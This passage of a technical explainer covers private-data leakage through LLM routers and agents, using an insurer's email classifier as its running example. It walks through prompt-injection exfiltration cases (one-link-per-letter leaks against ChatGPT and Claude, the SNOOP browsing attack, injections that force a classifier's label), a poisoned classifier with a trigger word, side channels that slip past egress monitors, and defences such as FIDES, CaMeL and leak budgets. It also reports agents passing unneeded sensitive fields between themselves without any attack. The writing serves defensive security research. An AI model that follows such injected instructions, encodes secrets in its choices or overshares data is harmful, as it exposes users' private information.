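| Urgency | Low, normal or high | 1.6 bits |
| Queue | Five queues | 2.3 bits |
| Date of accident | Any day in the past year | 8.5 bits |
| Amount claimed | Whole pounds from £0 to £9,999 | 13.3 bits |
| Email address | 64 letters or digits before a fixed domain | about 330 bits |
| Summary | 100 characters of free text | about 650 bits |

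Praetorian suggests, for example, that an email field should accept only valid email addresses. This would make stealing data this way harder, but a valid address can still hold two 128-bit keys. Even the amount field allows too many values to protect some secrets. It has as many possible values as a four-digit PIN, so an attacker could steal a PIN with one email, compared with at least six through the choice of queue. Numbers and dates can't carry instructions to another model, which is why Jacob and colleagues allowed numbers through, but both can still carry data.

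A tighter rule is to accept a value only if it appears word for word in the email, so that the model can't write its own. However, the attacker writes the email and could list a thousand different amounts, in which case the one that the model copies can reveal up to 10 bits. The insurer's software could pass any email with more than one candidate value to a member of staff, or the developer could keep the file away from the model that fills in the fields.

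### Links that the model may open but not write

Opening a web page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, so a model that can write its own addresses can put stolen data in them. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded with a copying rule like the one above, and attackers found the same gap in it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes an attack that leaks data through a fixed set of web addresses. Researchers at the security company Radware had shown that one malicious email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a user's Gmail account by adding the data to a web address. OpenAI then limited ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as given. Zvika Babo, also of Radware, got round this with a prepared set of addresses, each standing for a letter, a digit or a space. His malicious email sat in the inbox until the user asked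 ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. ChatGPT then opened the addresses that spelled out the data, without the user clicking on anything.

None of those requests broke OpenAI's rule, since ChatGPT had not altered any address. With 37 addresses to choose from, each request could reveal up to 5.2 bits. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so egress monitors, which inspect traffic leaving a company's network, would not have detected them. Babo also demonstrated a version that kept leaking the user's later conversations. Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026.

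OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a safeguard that checks whether a web address was already public. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records addresses that it finds on the public web. ChatGPT opens a page automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address, because an address that was public independently of any conversation is much less likely to contain that user's data. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

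OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found it inadequate. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request could start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. A strict list would also produce many warnings about harmless pages, and people would learn to click through them.

The index blocks addresses that exist only in an attacker's email, which makes an attack like Babo's harder. But OpenAI guarantees only that the agent will not quietly leak data through the address itself. If one owner has several pages in the index, the user's data could still affect which one ChatGPT opens, even though every address is public. OpenAI's post does not discuss that case.

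### The same gap in Claude

The flaw that Ayush Paul reported in Claude in July 2026 also let an attacker steal data with one link per letter, but Claude found the links on the attacker's own pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, developer documentation from before the report, stated that Claude could fetch links from earlier pages. It warned of "residual risk" and suggested that worried developers turn the tool off, limit how many times Claude could use it, or restrict it to certain domains.

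If each page has 26 links, limiting the tool to five uses still lets about 24 bits leak, enough for a PIN and a medical flag together. Restricting the tool to domains that no attacker controls or can monitor is much better, because the attacker then never sees which links the model chose.

Willison (2026) writes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Paul's site showed the malicious page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder to spot. Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally.

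Anthropic's fix, which stopped the tool from following links in pages it had opened, seems to apply to Claude's own chat product, so developers who build on Claude may still have to make the change themselves. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a Chinese edition of the documentation whose examples use the newer Claude Opus 5.5, the tool still allows links from earlier pages by default. Developers can turn these links off with the `url_sources` setting, and should do so if their agent reads private data.

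The same documentation describes a subtler way round the rule. By default, Claude may open any address that appears in the output of the developer's own tools. If one of those tools runs code that Claude has written, the code can print an address that Claude composed, which then counts as one that Claude was given. Anthropic advises excluding such a tool from the permitted sources. The tool that opens addresses also refuses any that seem to contain a password or access key, unless the password or key appears in the developer's instructions or the user's message. That check can't detect a key that Claude spells out through its choice of links.

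### What a website can learn from an agent's browsing

A website can observe more than which page an agent opens. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* tested six signals an agent gives off while browsing. In each test, a page offered four topics, one of which matched what the agent was looking for, and the researchers tried to identify that topic from the requests their server received. The table shows how often the agent produced a readable signal, and how often the researchers then identified the right topic.

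| Signal | Readable signal | Right topic, if readable | Estimated bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which page the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.5 |
| Whether it makes a request at all | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.3 |
| How many requests it makes | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.7 |
| The order of its requests | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| The delay before a request | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.3 |
| How much data it downloads | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.2 |

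The last column uses the other two to estimate how much an attacker learns, out of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four topics. It assumes that wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three topics and that an attacker learns nothing from an unreadable attempt. By this estimate, the choice of page reveals about five times as much as the delay. A defender should therefore deal with visible choices before timing, though an attacker who can try repeatedly can learn a yes-or-no fact from a weak signal.

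Offering more options didn't help the attacker. With 16 clearly different topics, accuracy fell to 50%, so each attempt revealed only about 1 bit, although the maximum, log₂(k), had doubled to 4 bits. Starting with broad topics and narrowing them down over several pages worked better. This method found a target four levels deep 49% of the time, compared with 14% for a single question.

The researchers built this narrowing approach into a full attack called SNOOP. The attacker adds a further-reading link to an ordinary web page, and the link leads to the attacker's site. The site offers pages on different subjects, and the agent opens the one that suits its user's question, then chooses again from a more specific list. The site contains no request for private data. The agent is doing what it should, as the insurer's router does when it sends "Any news?" to the existing-claims queue. But the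 attacker sees each choice before setting the next options, so more private data can leak with each one.

SNOOP was tested on four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, each running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 questions from the Stack Exchange sites and 378 turns of conversation with 26 fictional users. Results were measured by F1, which combines the share of inferred facts that were right with the share of true facts that the attacker found, and is 1 when both are perfect. SNOOP scored 0.89 for the subjects of the Stack Exchange questions and 0.80 for facts about the fictional users, such as their location or job. It needed about six attempts per question.

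These scores overstate how well the attack would work. They exclude runs that produced no readable trail (6% on the Stack Exchange questions and 17% on the conversations). The researchers also placed their link on 2,600 pages that the agents had visited in earlier runs, whereas a real attacker would have to guess which pages agents would visit.

The attack has a clearer advantage over a conventional injection, which told the agents outright to send private data to the attacker and succeeded in only 0.38% of cases. Four published defences, including FIDES, lowered SNOOP's scores by at most 0.03. As with the insurer's labels, each request is legitimate, so a filter has nothing to remove.

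The researchers' own defence did better, cutting both scores to 0.39. The software fetches a fixed number of pages without using the private data to choose them, and the agent then selects what it needs from the local copies, where no website can see the choice. Unlike the insurer's acknowledgement, a research agent's requests can't be fully independent of the private data, because the agent has to look for pages on the right subject.

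### Tool inputs, logs and messages between agents

Data can also leave in what an agent sends to an outside service, such as a calendar or a payment company. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) defines seven channels through which data can leak: final answers, messages between agents, shared memory, tool inputs, tool outputs, logs and saved files. Its 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. A channel counted as leaking if it contained any sensitive field the task did not need.

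Data leaked through tool inputs in 62% of scenarios with GPT-4o mini and 86% with Llama 3.3 70B, and the rates for the other three models fell in between. Logs leaked data more often because they recorded the model's reasoning. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, data leaked through tool inputs in 74% of scenarios and through logs in 85%. These rates come from only 100 scenarios per model, and all five models are old, so current ones may well leak less.

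The main experiment was larger, with 4,979 runs in which one agent gave work to another. Data leaked through final answers in 27.2% of runs, shared memory in 46.7% and messages between the agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked through the messages or memory but not the final answer. That figure is a share of all runs, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that a check on the final answer misses. Such a check would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked anywhere.

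The agents mostly leaked data without being attacked. Messages between them contained unnecessary data in 69.3% of runs with no attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. Cleaning the final answer did not change how often this happened. In a separate test, a filter cut leaks in the answer from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31%. A prototype that removed unnecessary fields from the messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

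A router that sent the customer's whole file with the email would add to this kind of leak. The insurer's separated intake avoids this.

However, a message between two agents in the same company is not a leak to the estranged relative, who can't read it. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal exposure, the private data that a system selects and uses, from external leakage, the part an attacker can recover from what the system shows. At the insurer, the whole file is exposed as soon as the classifier reads it, but only what affects the acknowledgement leaks to the relative. The paper describes any agent as a sequence of stages in which it selects items from a private source, assembles them into a prompt, runs the model, and produces something visible. It then counts how many distinct private items an attacker can recover in a fixed number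 of requests.

The share of data that leaked depended on the type of system. Agents that kept a memory of earlier interactions leaked almost everything they had retrieved. Systems that searched documents leaked often, but usually only part of what they had found. For agents that used tools, leakage depended heavily on what the system displayed and which company's model it used. Searching the output for exact matches missed leaks that were clear from the meaning.

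### A checklist for a router

An outcome can leak private data only if an outsider can see it and it depends on that data. A developer should check both for everything the router causes to happen, including things that other software does after the classifier has answered. For the insurer, the list might look like this:

| Outcome | Which outsider can see it | How it could depend on private data | Fix |
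|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the acknowledgement | The sender | The classifier, or a rule, reads the file first | Choose the wording before opening the file |
| Time until the acknowledgement | The sender | A lookup runs first, and takes longer for some customers | Send every reply after the same delay |
| An error or no reply | The sender | A classifier that has read the file returns an invalid label for some customers | Send a standard acknowledgement anyway |
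| Details repeated in the reply | The sender | The model that extracted them could see the file | Leave them out, or extract them without the file |
| Links and images in the email | Whoever runs the site, perhaps the garage | Only some queues' software opens them | Block them in every queue |
| Messages to repairers | The garage | Only some routes trigger one | Send one for every invoice, or none |
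| Inputs to outside services | The company that runs the service | The request includes fields from the file | Send only fields on a fixed list |
| Logs | An outside monitoring company, or an intruder | They record the prompt or the file | Record only the label, and limit who can read it |

The rows for links and repairers' messages matter most for the garage, which never sees the acknowledgement. If the claims team's email program loads images automatically and the billing team's doesn't, the garage could learn which team received its invoice by including an image and seeing whether it loads. Images are useful to staff, so rather than block them, the insurer may prefer to have its software fetch copies when the email arrives, before the classifier runs.

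A verified customer can safely see a reply that depends on their own claim, as long as an injection by somebody else can't change what the reply reveals or who receives it. The developer therefore has to fill in the second column for each possible attacker, not just the usual sender.

The insurer also needs to update the list when it changes the system. Suppose it sends everyone an identical acknowledgement, and later adds a case number so that customers can follow up. If each queue numbers its own cases, the number will probably show which queue the email went to, and the relative can read the route again. Numbering all cases in one sequence would avoid this.

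## What can an injection still do when the classifier holds no secrets?

Suppose the insurer has adopted both defences, so its classifier has no tools and sees only the email and the queue descriptions. The estranged relative can no longer make the route depend on the policyholder's file, but can still use an injection to choose the route. If the software passes the email on, the handler also reads the injection.

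### Choosing the queue

In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how easily an attacker can choose the answer given by TypeSafe's Jev. Jev picks an answer from a list and gives each option a probability, rather than writing text. On one set of tasks, it cost 0.36% as much as GPT-6. The researchers had Jev sort 200 support requests between billing, technical support and delivery. None belonged in billing, and Jev sorted them all correctly. The researchers then added text to each request to try to get it sent to billing.

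Four standard injection techniques succeeded between 2.5% and 96.5% of the time. Two attacks designed for Jev moved all 200 requests. One was a single fixed passage that the researchers had refined on a different model, without feedback from Jev. Restricting Jev to three answers didn't stop this, because "billing" is a valid answer. A large model trained heavily to resist injections would probably do better, but the tests didn't include one.

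This power is often of little use. The relative can reach the claims queue by sending an ordinary email about a claim. An injection adds more when someone other than the attacker sends the email. For example, a policyholder might complain about a botched repair and attach the garage's invoice as evidence. An injection in the invoice could send the complaint to billing, where it may sit unread.

An attacker may also want to avoid a queue. If the classifier decides which claims go to the fraud team, an injection can keep a false claim away from that team.

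The danger is greatest when software acts on the label alone. Wang and colleagues also asked Jev whether customers wanted to cancel a subscription. None of the 200 did, but both Jev-specific attacks got a "yes" every time. When Jev rated how serious a problem was, the same attacks got the top rating about 97% of the time. If the insurer's software cancelled a policy whenever the classifier returned "cancel", the garage could end a customer's cover. Software should use the label to choose who looks at an email, and should never approve or cancel anything based on the label alone.

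Developers may also download a classifier that somebody has tampered with. Wang and colleagues trained NanoJev, a small open model of the same kind, on data in which 5% or 10% of the examples were poisoned. The model then sent requests containing a particular word or name to billing 76% to 100% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary requests rose from 84% before this training to between 90% and 94%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would prefer the tampered model.

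### The most powerful handler within reach

Suppose the relative's email reaches the claims queue, where a model that can open files handles it. If the model opens whichever file matches the policy number in the email, it may tell the relative about the cancer treatment, which is much worse than the original leak of 2.32 bits per email. If the software lets the model open only files that the verified sender is allowed to see, the relative gets only a request to log in. The classifier holds no secrets in either case, so the protection has to come from checking the sender's rights.

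For sensitive actions, Wang and colleagues likewise recommend that the application check the model's decision against trusted data and confirm that the action is authorised before carrying it out. They have not tested how well this works with Jev.

An attacker who can choose any label will choose the most useful one, so the risk depends on the most powerful handler on the list, even if ordinary emails almost never reach it. Suppose the insurer uses the same router for its own staff and adds a sixth queue, an IT assistant that can search every policy. The queue is described as "staff only", but that description is only text in the classifier's prompt. The software should accept the sixth label only when the sender has logged in as a member of staff, so that no wording in an outsider's email can get it routed to the assistant.

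Testing each handler alone can miss this problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes attacks on the messages and metadata that decide which agent acts next. These attacks worked even when earlier injection methods failed against the same models.

### What the handler receives

If the handler is a model and the software gives it the original email, the injection reaches a model that can read private data. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports tests on a system of six agents, in which injections carried by messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Filters on incoming text did not inspect those messages. A filter on the insurer's inbox would similarly miss an instruction that the classifier had rewritten in a summary.

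The developer can choose how much of the email goes to the handler:

| Handler receives | What an injection can still do | What the handler loses |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Choose a wrong label | Everything else the customer wrote |
| Label and typed fields | Also supply false values | Anything that doesn't fit a field |
| Label and a written summary | Possibly pass on instructions | Details that the summary leaves out |
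| Full email | Give the handler instructions directly | Nothing |

A label is enough when the answer depends mainly on the customer's record, as it does for many billing questions. The developer can make labels more useful by replacing five broad ones with fifty narrow ones, such as "payment date". If the classifier could read the file, this change would raise the maximum leak from 2.32 bits to 5.64. Because it can't, the longer list reveals nothing more about the file, but every action triggered by the new labels has to be safe for any sender to set off.

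Typed fields carry some of the information that the label leaves out, as they did for the bug-fixing agent. But Jacob and colleagues don't try to prevent attacks that supply false information, so the insurer still has to check amounts and dates against its records.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare these steps for their medical chatbot. An injection could survive in the chatbot's summary of the patient's symptoms, perhaps in characters that the doctor can't see. Deleting the summary prevents this, but then the chatbot's explanation of the doctor's answer can't respond to anything the patient said. A form with no free-text fields can't carry an injection. They expect it to preserve most of the chatbot's usefulness if the symptoms fit the form, but they did not measure this.

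*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) reports results for a related problem, in which one agent takes over a task from another. The second agent met all of a task's criteria in 57.9% of cases when it had the full history, 52.1% with a structured record, 44.7% with a recent transcript and 42.8% with a written summary. These results are a good reason to prefer fields to a summary, and fields can also be safer. However, the gains from a structured record varied with the model that received it, and such a record is safe only if it has no free-text fields.

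The insurer can choose differently for each queue. A handler that only answers general questions about opening hours or types of cover can read the whole email, because it has no private data to leak. A handler that opens files should get only the label and typed fields.

### Yes-or-no gates

Some applications use a classifier to decide whether an assistant should answer a message at all. In their furniture shop example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a classifier that checks whether a customer's message is about furniture. Because it makes one decision for the whole message, it may admit an unrelated request that comes with a furniture question. Their booking assistant has the same weakness, and any injection in an admitted message reaches an agent that can change the calendar.

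This can happen even when the classifier makes no mistake. If the insurer's gate asks whether an email is about insurance, the right answer for the garage's invoice is "yes", even if the invoice contains an injection. A better question is whether the email contains anything *not* about insurance. That would catch a simple mixed message, but the gate is also a model, so an injection may change its answer.

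A gate can still catch many unwanted messages. On six security benchmarks covering injections, jailbreaks and harmful text, Jev classified 87% to 99% of examples correctly after Wang and colleagues adjusted its threshold. They did not run these benchmarks with attacks designed to fool Jev, though such attacks had rerouted every request in the routing test. The insurer could use a gate to reduce off-topic messages, but shouldn't grant a message any permissions for passing it.

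A router that gives each email one label has a similar problem. If a customer asks about a bill and a claim in one email, the handler for one subject receives the text about both.

### Routers that choose between models

Researchers have also measured attacks on routers that choose which model answers a question. *RerouteGuard* covers four that chose between GPT-4o and the cheaper Mixtral-8x7B, with thresholds that sent about half of the questions to each. The attacker put a prepared passage in front of a question. The table shows how often this changed the router's choice when the attacker could see the router's scores.

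| Router | To the expensive model | To the cheap model | To the cheap model, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small text classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% |
| Matrix factorisation, a learned scoring formula | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Comparison with similar past questions | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% |

The first two columns come from 100 maths problems, and the last from 250 harmful prompts. Each rate counts only questions that would otherwise have gone to the other model. With the matrix factorisation router, the attack raised the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 42.8% to 73.4%, because the cheap model refused less often.

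It was easier to push questions towards the expensive model than towards the cheaper one. Inside the Llama router, simple questions with an added passage looked more like complex questions, so the router treated them as hard. The passages don't have to contain an instruction, and some were unreadable strings, so a filter that looks for commands could miss them.

The proposed defence is a small model that compares each new question with four normal ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. It takes 0.009 seconds and detected nearly all of the attacks, though it flagged about 4% of genuinely complex questions. Having the four routers vote didn't help, because a passage that worked on one usually worked on the others. The defence stopped attackers who could see its scores and adapted to them, but attackers with full access to its internals succeeded 26% to 32% of the time.

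These numbers don't apply directly to a router that chooses handlers. A choice between two models runs along a single scale from easy questions to hard ones, and one passage can push almost any question along it, whereas the insurer's queues have no such scale. But Wang and colleagues found a single passage that moved every request to billing, so the insurer should expect attackers to reuse wording that works. Its detector would need training on its own emails. If the insurer received 1,000 genuine emails a day and the detector flagged 4% of them, staff would have 40 to check, probably far more than the number of attacks.

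An attacker who wants a harmful answer looks for the weakest model, while one who wants private data looks for the handler with the most access. The insurer could tolerate a 30% attack success rate if every handler checked the sender's access rights, because a misrouted email would mostly cause delay.

### When the message itself is the secret

Limits on stored records can't protect what the customer writes in the email. A customer who asks whether the policy covers chemotherapy reveals a health problem, and the classifier has to read the question to route it. Anyone who can see the route learns something about the question, even without an injection.

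Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, studied this leak in routers that choose between models. Companies often send their requests through software called a gateway, which can record which model answered each one, for billing or monitoring. Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found that at least six could keep these records, linked to the person or account that made the request, without storing any text. Two, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do this by default. An employer could turn off message logging and still see which employees' questions went to which model.

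Chen replayed 982,067 real chatbot requests from 97,742 users through RouteLLM, an open router, set to send half of ordinary requests to a stronger model. Medical requests reached the stronger model only 19% of the time, 33 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. One routing decision reveals little, but many decisions about the same person's requests reveal more. Chen compared users who asked about medical matters in at least a fifth of their requests with users who never did. A simulated observer saw only how many of each person's first 20 requests had gone to the stronger model.

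The result was an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.71. This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen frequent medical asker above a randomly chosen person who never asks medical questions, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The length of the requests alone gave 0.54. A router that chose by subject gave 0.92, which Chen treats as an upper estimate because the router's labels helped select the requests that counted as medical.

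An AUC of 0.71 is too low to identify individuals reliably. About one in 17 people in this test often asked medical questions. If the scores followed bell curves and the observer picked out the highest-scoring tenth of people, about one in six of those picked would be people who often asked medical questions. The finding is also tentative, because Chen missed a target of 0.75 set in advance and relied on a language model to label the medical requests. Only 70% of that model's medical labels agreed with reference labels assigned by another model.

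Chen's main mitigation makes every topic reach the stronger model equally often. The software groups requests by length. Within each group, it sends the same share of each topic to the stronger model, starting with the requests the router scored highest. With accurate topic labels, this cut the 33-point gap to 0.1 points. On a benchmark that recorded how well each model had answered, it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points and reduced the cost by 2% to 4%. The loss was small partly because RouteLLM was already 1.3 points less accurate than a random choice with the same budget.

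With a lightweight topic classifier, the gap only halved. Even accurate labels didn't fully hide who was asking. The AUC across 20 requests fell from 0.72 to 0.60, still above chance. Chen also tried forcing each person's share of requests to the stronger model to exactly half. This hid the total after an even number of requests, but the router kept only 23% of its benefit by its own estimate. The constraint also made every second choice the reverse of the one before, so an observer who read only the odd-numbered choices still reached an AUC of 0.73.

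The insurer can't balance its queues this way, because it would have to send billing questions to the claims team. Logging only the label, as advised earlier, therefore isn't enough if the label itself is sensitive. The insurer can use broad names, such as "new claims" rather than "cancer claims", limit who can see which queue a customer's emails went to, and delete those records when it no longer needs them.

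The leak can be more precise if the policyholder mentions the treatment in a covering note for the garage's invoice, because an injection in the invoice can then make the route depend on what the note says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "map-reduce" pattern that would help, in which a separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer. The insurer could classify the note and the invoice separately, then combine the two labels with a fixed rule. The injection could still choose the invoice's label, but that label couldn't depend on the note. The pattern wouldn't help if the invoice mentioned the treatment.

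## What can be done when the classifier must read private data?

Suppose the insurer also runs a nurse service by email. "I've had a temperature since last night" is a minor complaint from most policyholders but possibly an emergency from one who is having chemotherapy, so sorting the emails correctly requires the medical history. If the history were just a few structured fields, the classifier could read only the email, and a fixed rule could combine its label with those fields. But doctors' letters are free text, and the importance of a symptom can depend on details that no field records.

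The developer can still try the map-reduce pattern, in which one model call reads the history and returns a short list of risk factors, another reads the email, and ordinary code combines the answers. An injection in the email then can't reach anything in the history beyond those risk factors. If this doesn't sort emails accurately enough, one model has to read both texts, and an injection in the email can make the route depend on anything in the history. The developer can then only make the leak smaller, slower or easier to notice.

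Checking who sent the email is still the first step, but it doesn't stop an estranged relative who knows the policyholder's password. The calculations below assume that the relative has used the password to pass this check, that the service has five queues, each with a different acknowledgement, and that the file still contains the four-digit PIN for the phone line.

### Tracking where data goes

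Information-flow control labels each value with who may see it, and ordinary code checks the labels before anything leaves the system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version, FIDES. A label can be a list of permitted readers, and a value derived from two others may go only to people on both lists. For example, if an outsider and the staff may read an email, and the policyholder and the staff may read the file, only the staff may read a route computed from both. A second label records whether an outsider could have influenced the value.

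In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES handles it like this:

1. The software fetches the emails, labels them untrusted and stores them in variables that the planning model can't see.
2. A quarantined model reads them and answers one yes-or-no question, whether there is a meeting request.
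3. The planning model looks at the answer. The policy can allow this, even though the answer comes from untrusted text, because an attacker controls only one bit of it.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the details of the meeting in another variable, and the planning model creates the event without reading them.

An attacker can invent a meeting this way but can't tell the assistant to forward the mailbox.

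The insurer is worried about what one bit tells the relative, rather than what it does to the planning model. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could also release private data when its type allows few enough possible values. A yes-or-no answer about cancer treatment would qualify, but their tests never used this exception. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, object that a reviewer looking at a particular run couldn't tell a harmless release from a leak.

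FIDES's formal guarantee also doesn't cover the router's leak. It covers private data that the software copies into something public, but not what an observer infers from which tools the agent calls, in what order, or when. Costa and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a stricter guarantee would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private. At the insurer, only the choice among stock replies depends on the file, so the leak is of the kind the guarantee leaves out.

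Even without the stricter guarantee, the checks reduce the number of tasks agents complete. This table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when they were not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
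| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, no injection in the test broke the policies, while 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. FIDES completes more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, except on travel tasks. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised its success on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

### The account balance and the branch not taken

In CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, a planning model writes a short program from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), every value in that program carries a tag listing its sources and permitted readers, and CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call.

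Garby and colleagues test the tags on an agent that manages a customer's bank account. A program tells the agent to email an outsider if the balance is above some threshold. The email's text is the same for every customer, like the insurer's acknowledgements, but sending it reveals that the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL blocks the email because the decision to send it depended on a private value.

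A slightly longer program gets past CaMeL, which updates a variable's tag only when the program assigns to it. An attacker can arrange for a high balance to make the program *skip* an assignment, so the variable reveals that the balance is high while still tagged "public". Researchers have known of this flaw in run-time tracking since the 1970s.

The other gap is that CaMeL may try again when a policy blocks a program, and the code that does so is outside the part that tracks data. Whether a program was blocked can depend on the secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts may reveal the whole secret. CaMeL's developers acknowledge the problem and censor the error messages that pass from one attempt to the next, but Garby and colleagues point out that this provides no guarantee.

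Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list other side channels, which are ways for a system's behaviour to reveal a value it never outputs. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the site's owner can read the number by counting visits. An error that occurs only for some values reveals one bit, and the time a step takes can do the same. They propose merging repeated requests into one, returning errors in the same form as results, and padding every step to its longest possible duration. They report no tests of these fixes.

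*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the guarantee behind designs like CaMeL holds only if the quarantined model controls no part of the program's path. A router breaks this condition because its purpose is to let a model that reads untrusted text choose the path.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites a completion rate of 77% on AgentDojo with CaMeL, compared with 84% with no defence. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and it completed 67% without its policies and 37.5% with them. These figures are rough because they come from only 16 tasks, run three times each, but the completion rate fell just as much with a second model. The developer of a system that handles medical records would need the policies.

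### What the 2026 follow-ups add

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language that also tracks conditions and retries. They used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to prove that private values in this language can't affect public outputs, except by affecting whether a program finishes. An agent written in the language completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, both on a task where the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified.

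Like CaMeL's stricter mode, this language would probably stop the insurer's router from sending its acknowledgement. The developer would have to make the acknowledgement independent of the route or write an explicit exception. Sound information-flow tracking keeps a developer from overlooking the leak, but it can't remove the leak from a useful route.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that hand work to one another, as a router does. Even when CaMeL protected every agent, an agent could paste untrusted text into its instructions to the next agent, which then treated the text as coming from its user. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% when the software passed outside text through a separate channel. Nearly all the successful attacks on undefended agents were against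 GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence.

On another set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, so the loss may shrink as models improve. These agents ran without policies on private data, and adding them would probably have lowered success further. Peters-Gill and colleagues also accept that untrusted data can still select among the branches of the original plan, which is all an attacker needs from a router.

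*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes a leak of the same kind. The attacker asks an assistant to tidy a list that mixes real private records with invented ones. The assistant refuses to delete the real ones, and this reveals which records are real. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every write or share outside the assistant's conversation. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. Across all the tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, while the best alternative completed 75.9%.

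FlowSeal finds leaks partly by having a separate model compare the protected records with what the assistant is about to write. An acknowledgement from the billing queue does not resemble anything in a medical history, so this comparison would probably let it through. FlowSeal is also not meant to stop prompt injection or timing attacks.

### Making every reply look the same

The simplest way to shrink the leak is to send the same acknowledgement from every queue. The sender can then distinguish only one outcome, which reveals log₂(1) = 0 bits. The classifier can read the whole file and choose among any number of queues, as long as nothing the sender sees depends on the choice. It is safest to send the acknowledgement when the email arrives, before the classifier runs.

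But the relative can still learn the route from the reply a few hours later if a nurse answers some people and a pharmacist answers others. The insurer can sign every reply "Customer care", though the content may still show who wrote it. A better fix is to send the real answer to the phone number or address in the policyholder's file, whoever wrote in. Someone who has only the password then sees just the acknowledgement, provided they can't use the password to change those contact details.

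Timing is harder to hide. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested a monitor that checks the messages an agent sends, and measured how much an attacker could communicate through the gaps between them. Rounding the times at which messages were sent left about a fifth of the channel open. Sending messages on a fixed schedule closed it, because the gaps no longer depended on what the agent was doing.

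The insurer could send all routine answers at nine the next morning. If any answer isn't ready by then, the software should send everyone a standard holding message that morning. Otherwise, an injection could leak a bit by making one customer's email take longer. But the insurer can't make a person on chemotherapy who has a fever wait until nine. If it sends urgent answers within the hour and the rest the next morning, an observer learns at most one bit per email. That protects the PIN a little better, but it doesn't protect the medical flag, which is only one bit.

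### Leak budgets

A leak budget limits how much all the replies together can give away. Suppose the insurer lets the classifier read the file for only three emails per policy number. Three emails can produce 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different sequences of queues. An attacker who chooses the questions well can divide the 10,000 possible PINs into 125 groups of 80, so 80 candidates remain. With three attempts on the phone line, the attacker would then succeed 3.75% of the time, up from 0.03%.

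In general, with k visible outcomes, n emails and M equally likely secrets, the chance of guessing the secret in one attempt is at most kⁿ/M. A 128-bit key is effectively as safe after three emails as before, but the first email is enough to reveal the medical flag. With the two speeds of reply instead of five acknowledgements, three emails would give only eight possible outcomes and leave 1,250 possible PINs.

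What the software counts matters as much as the limit:

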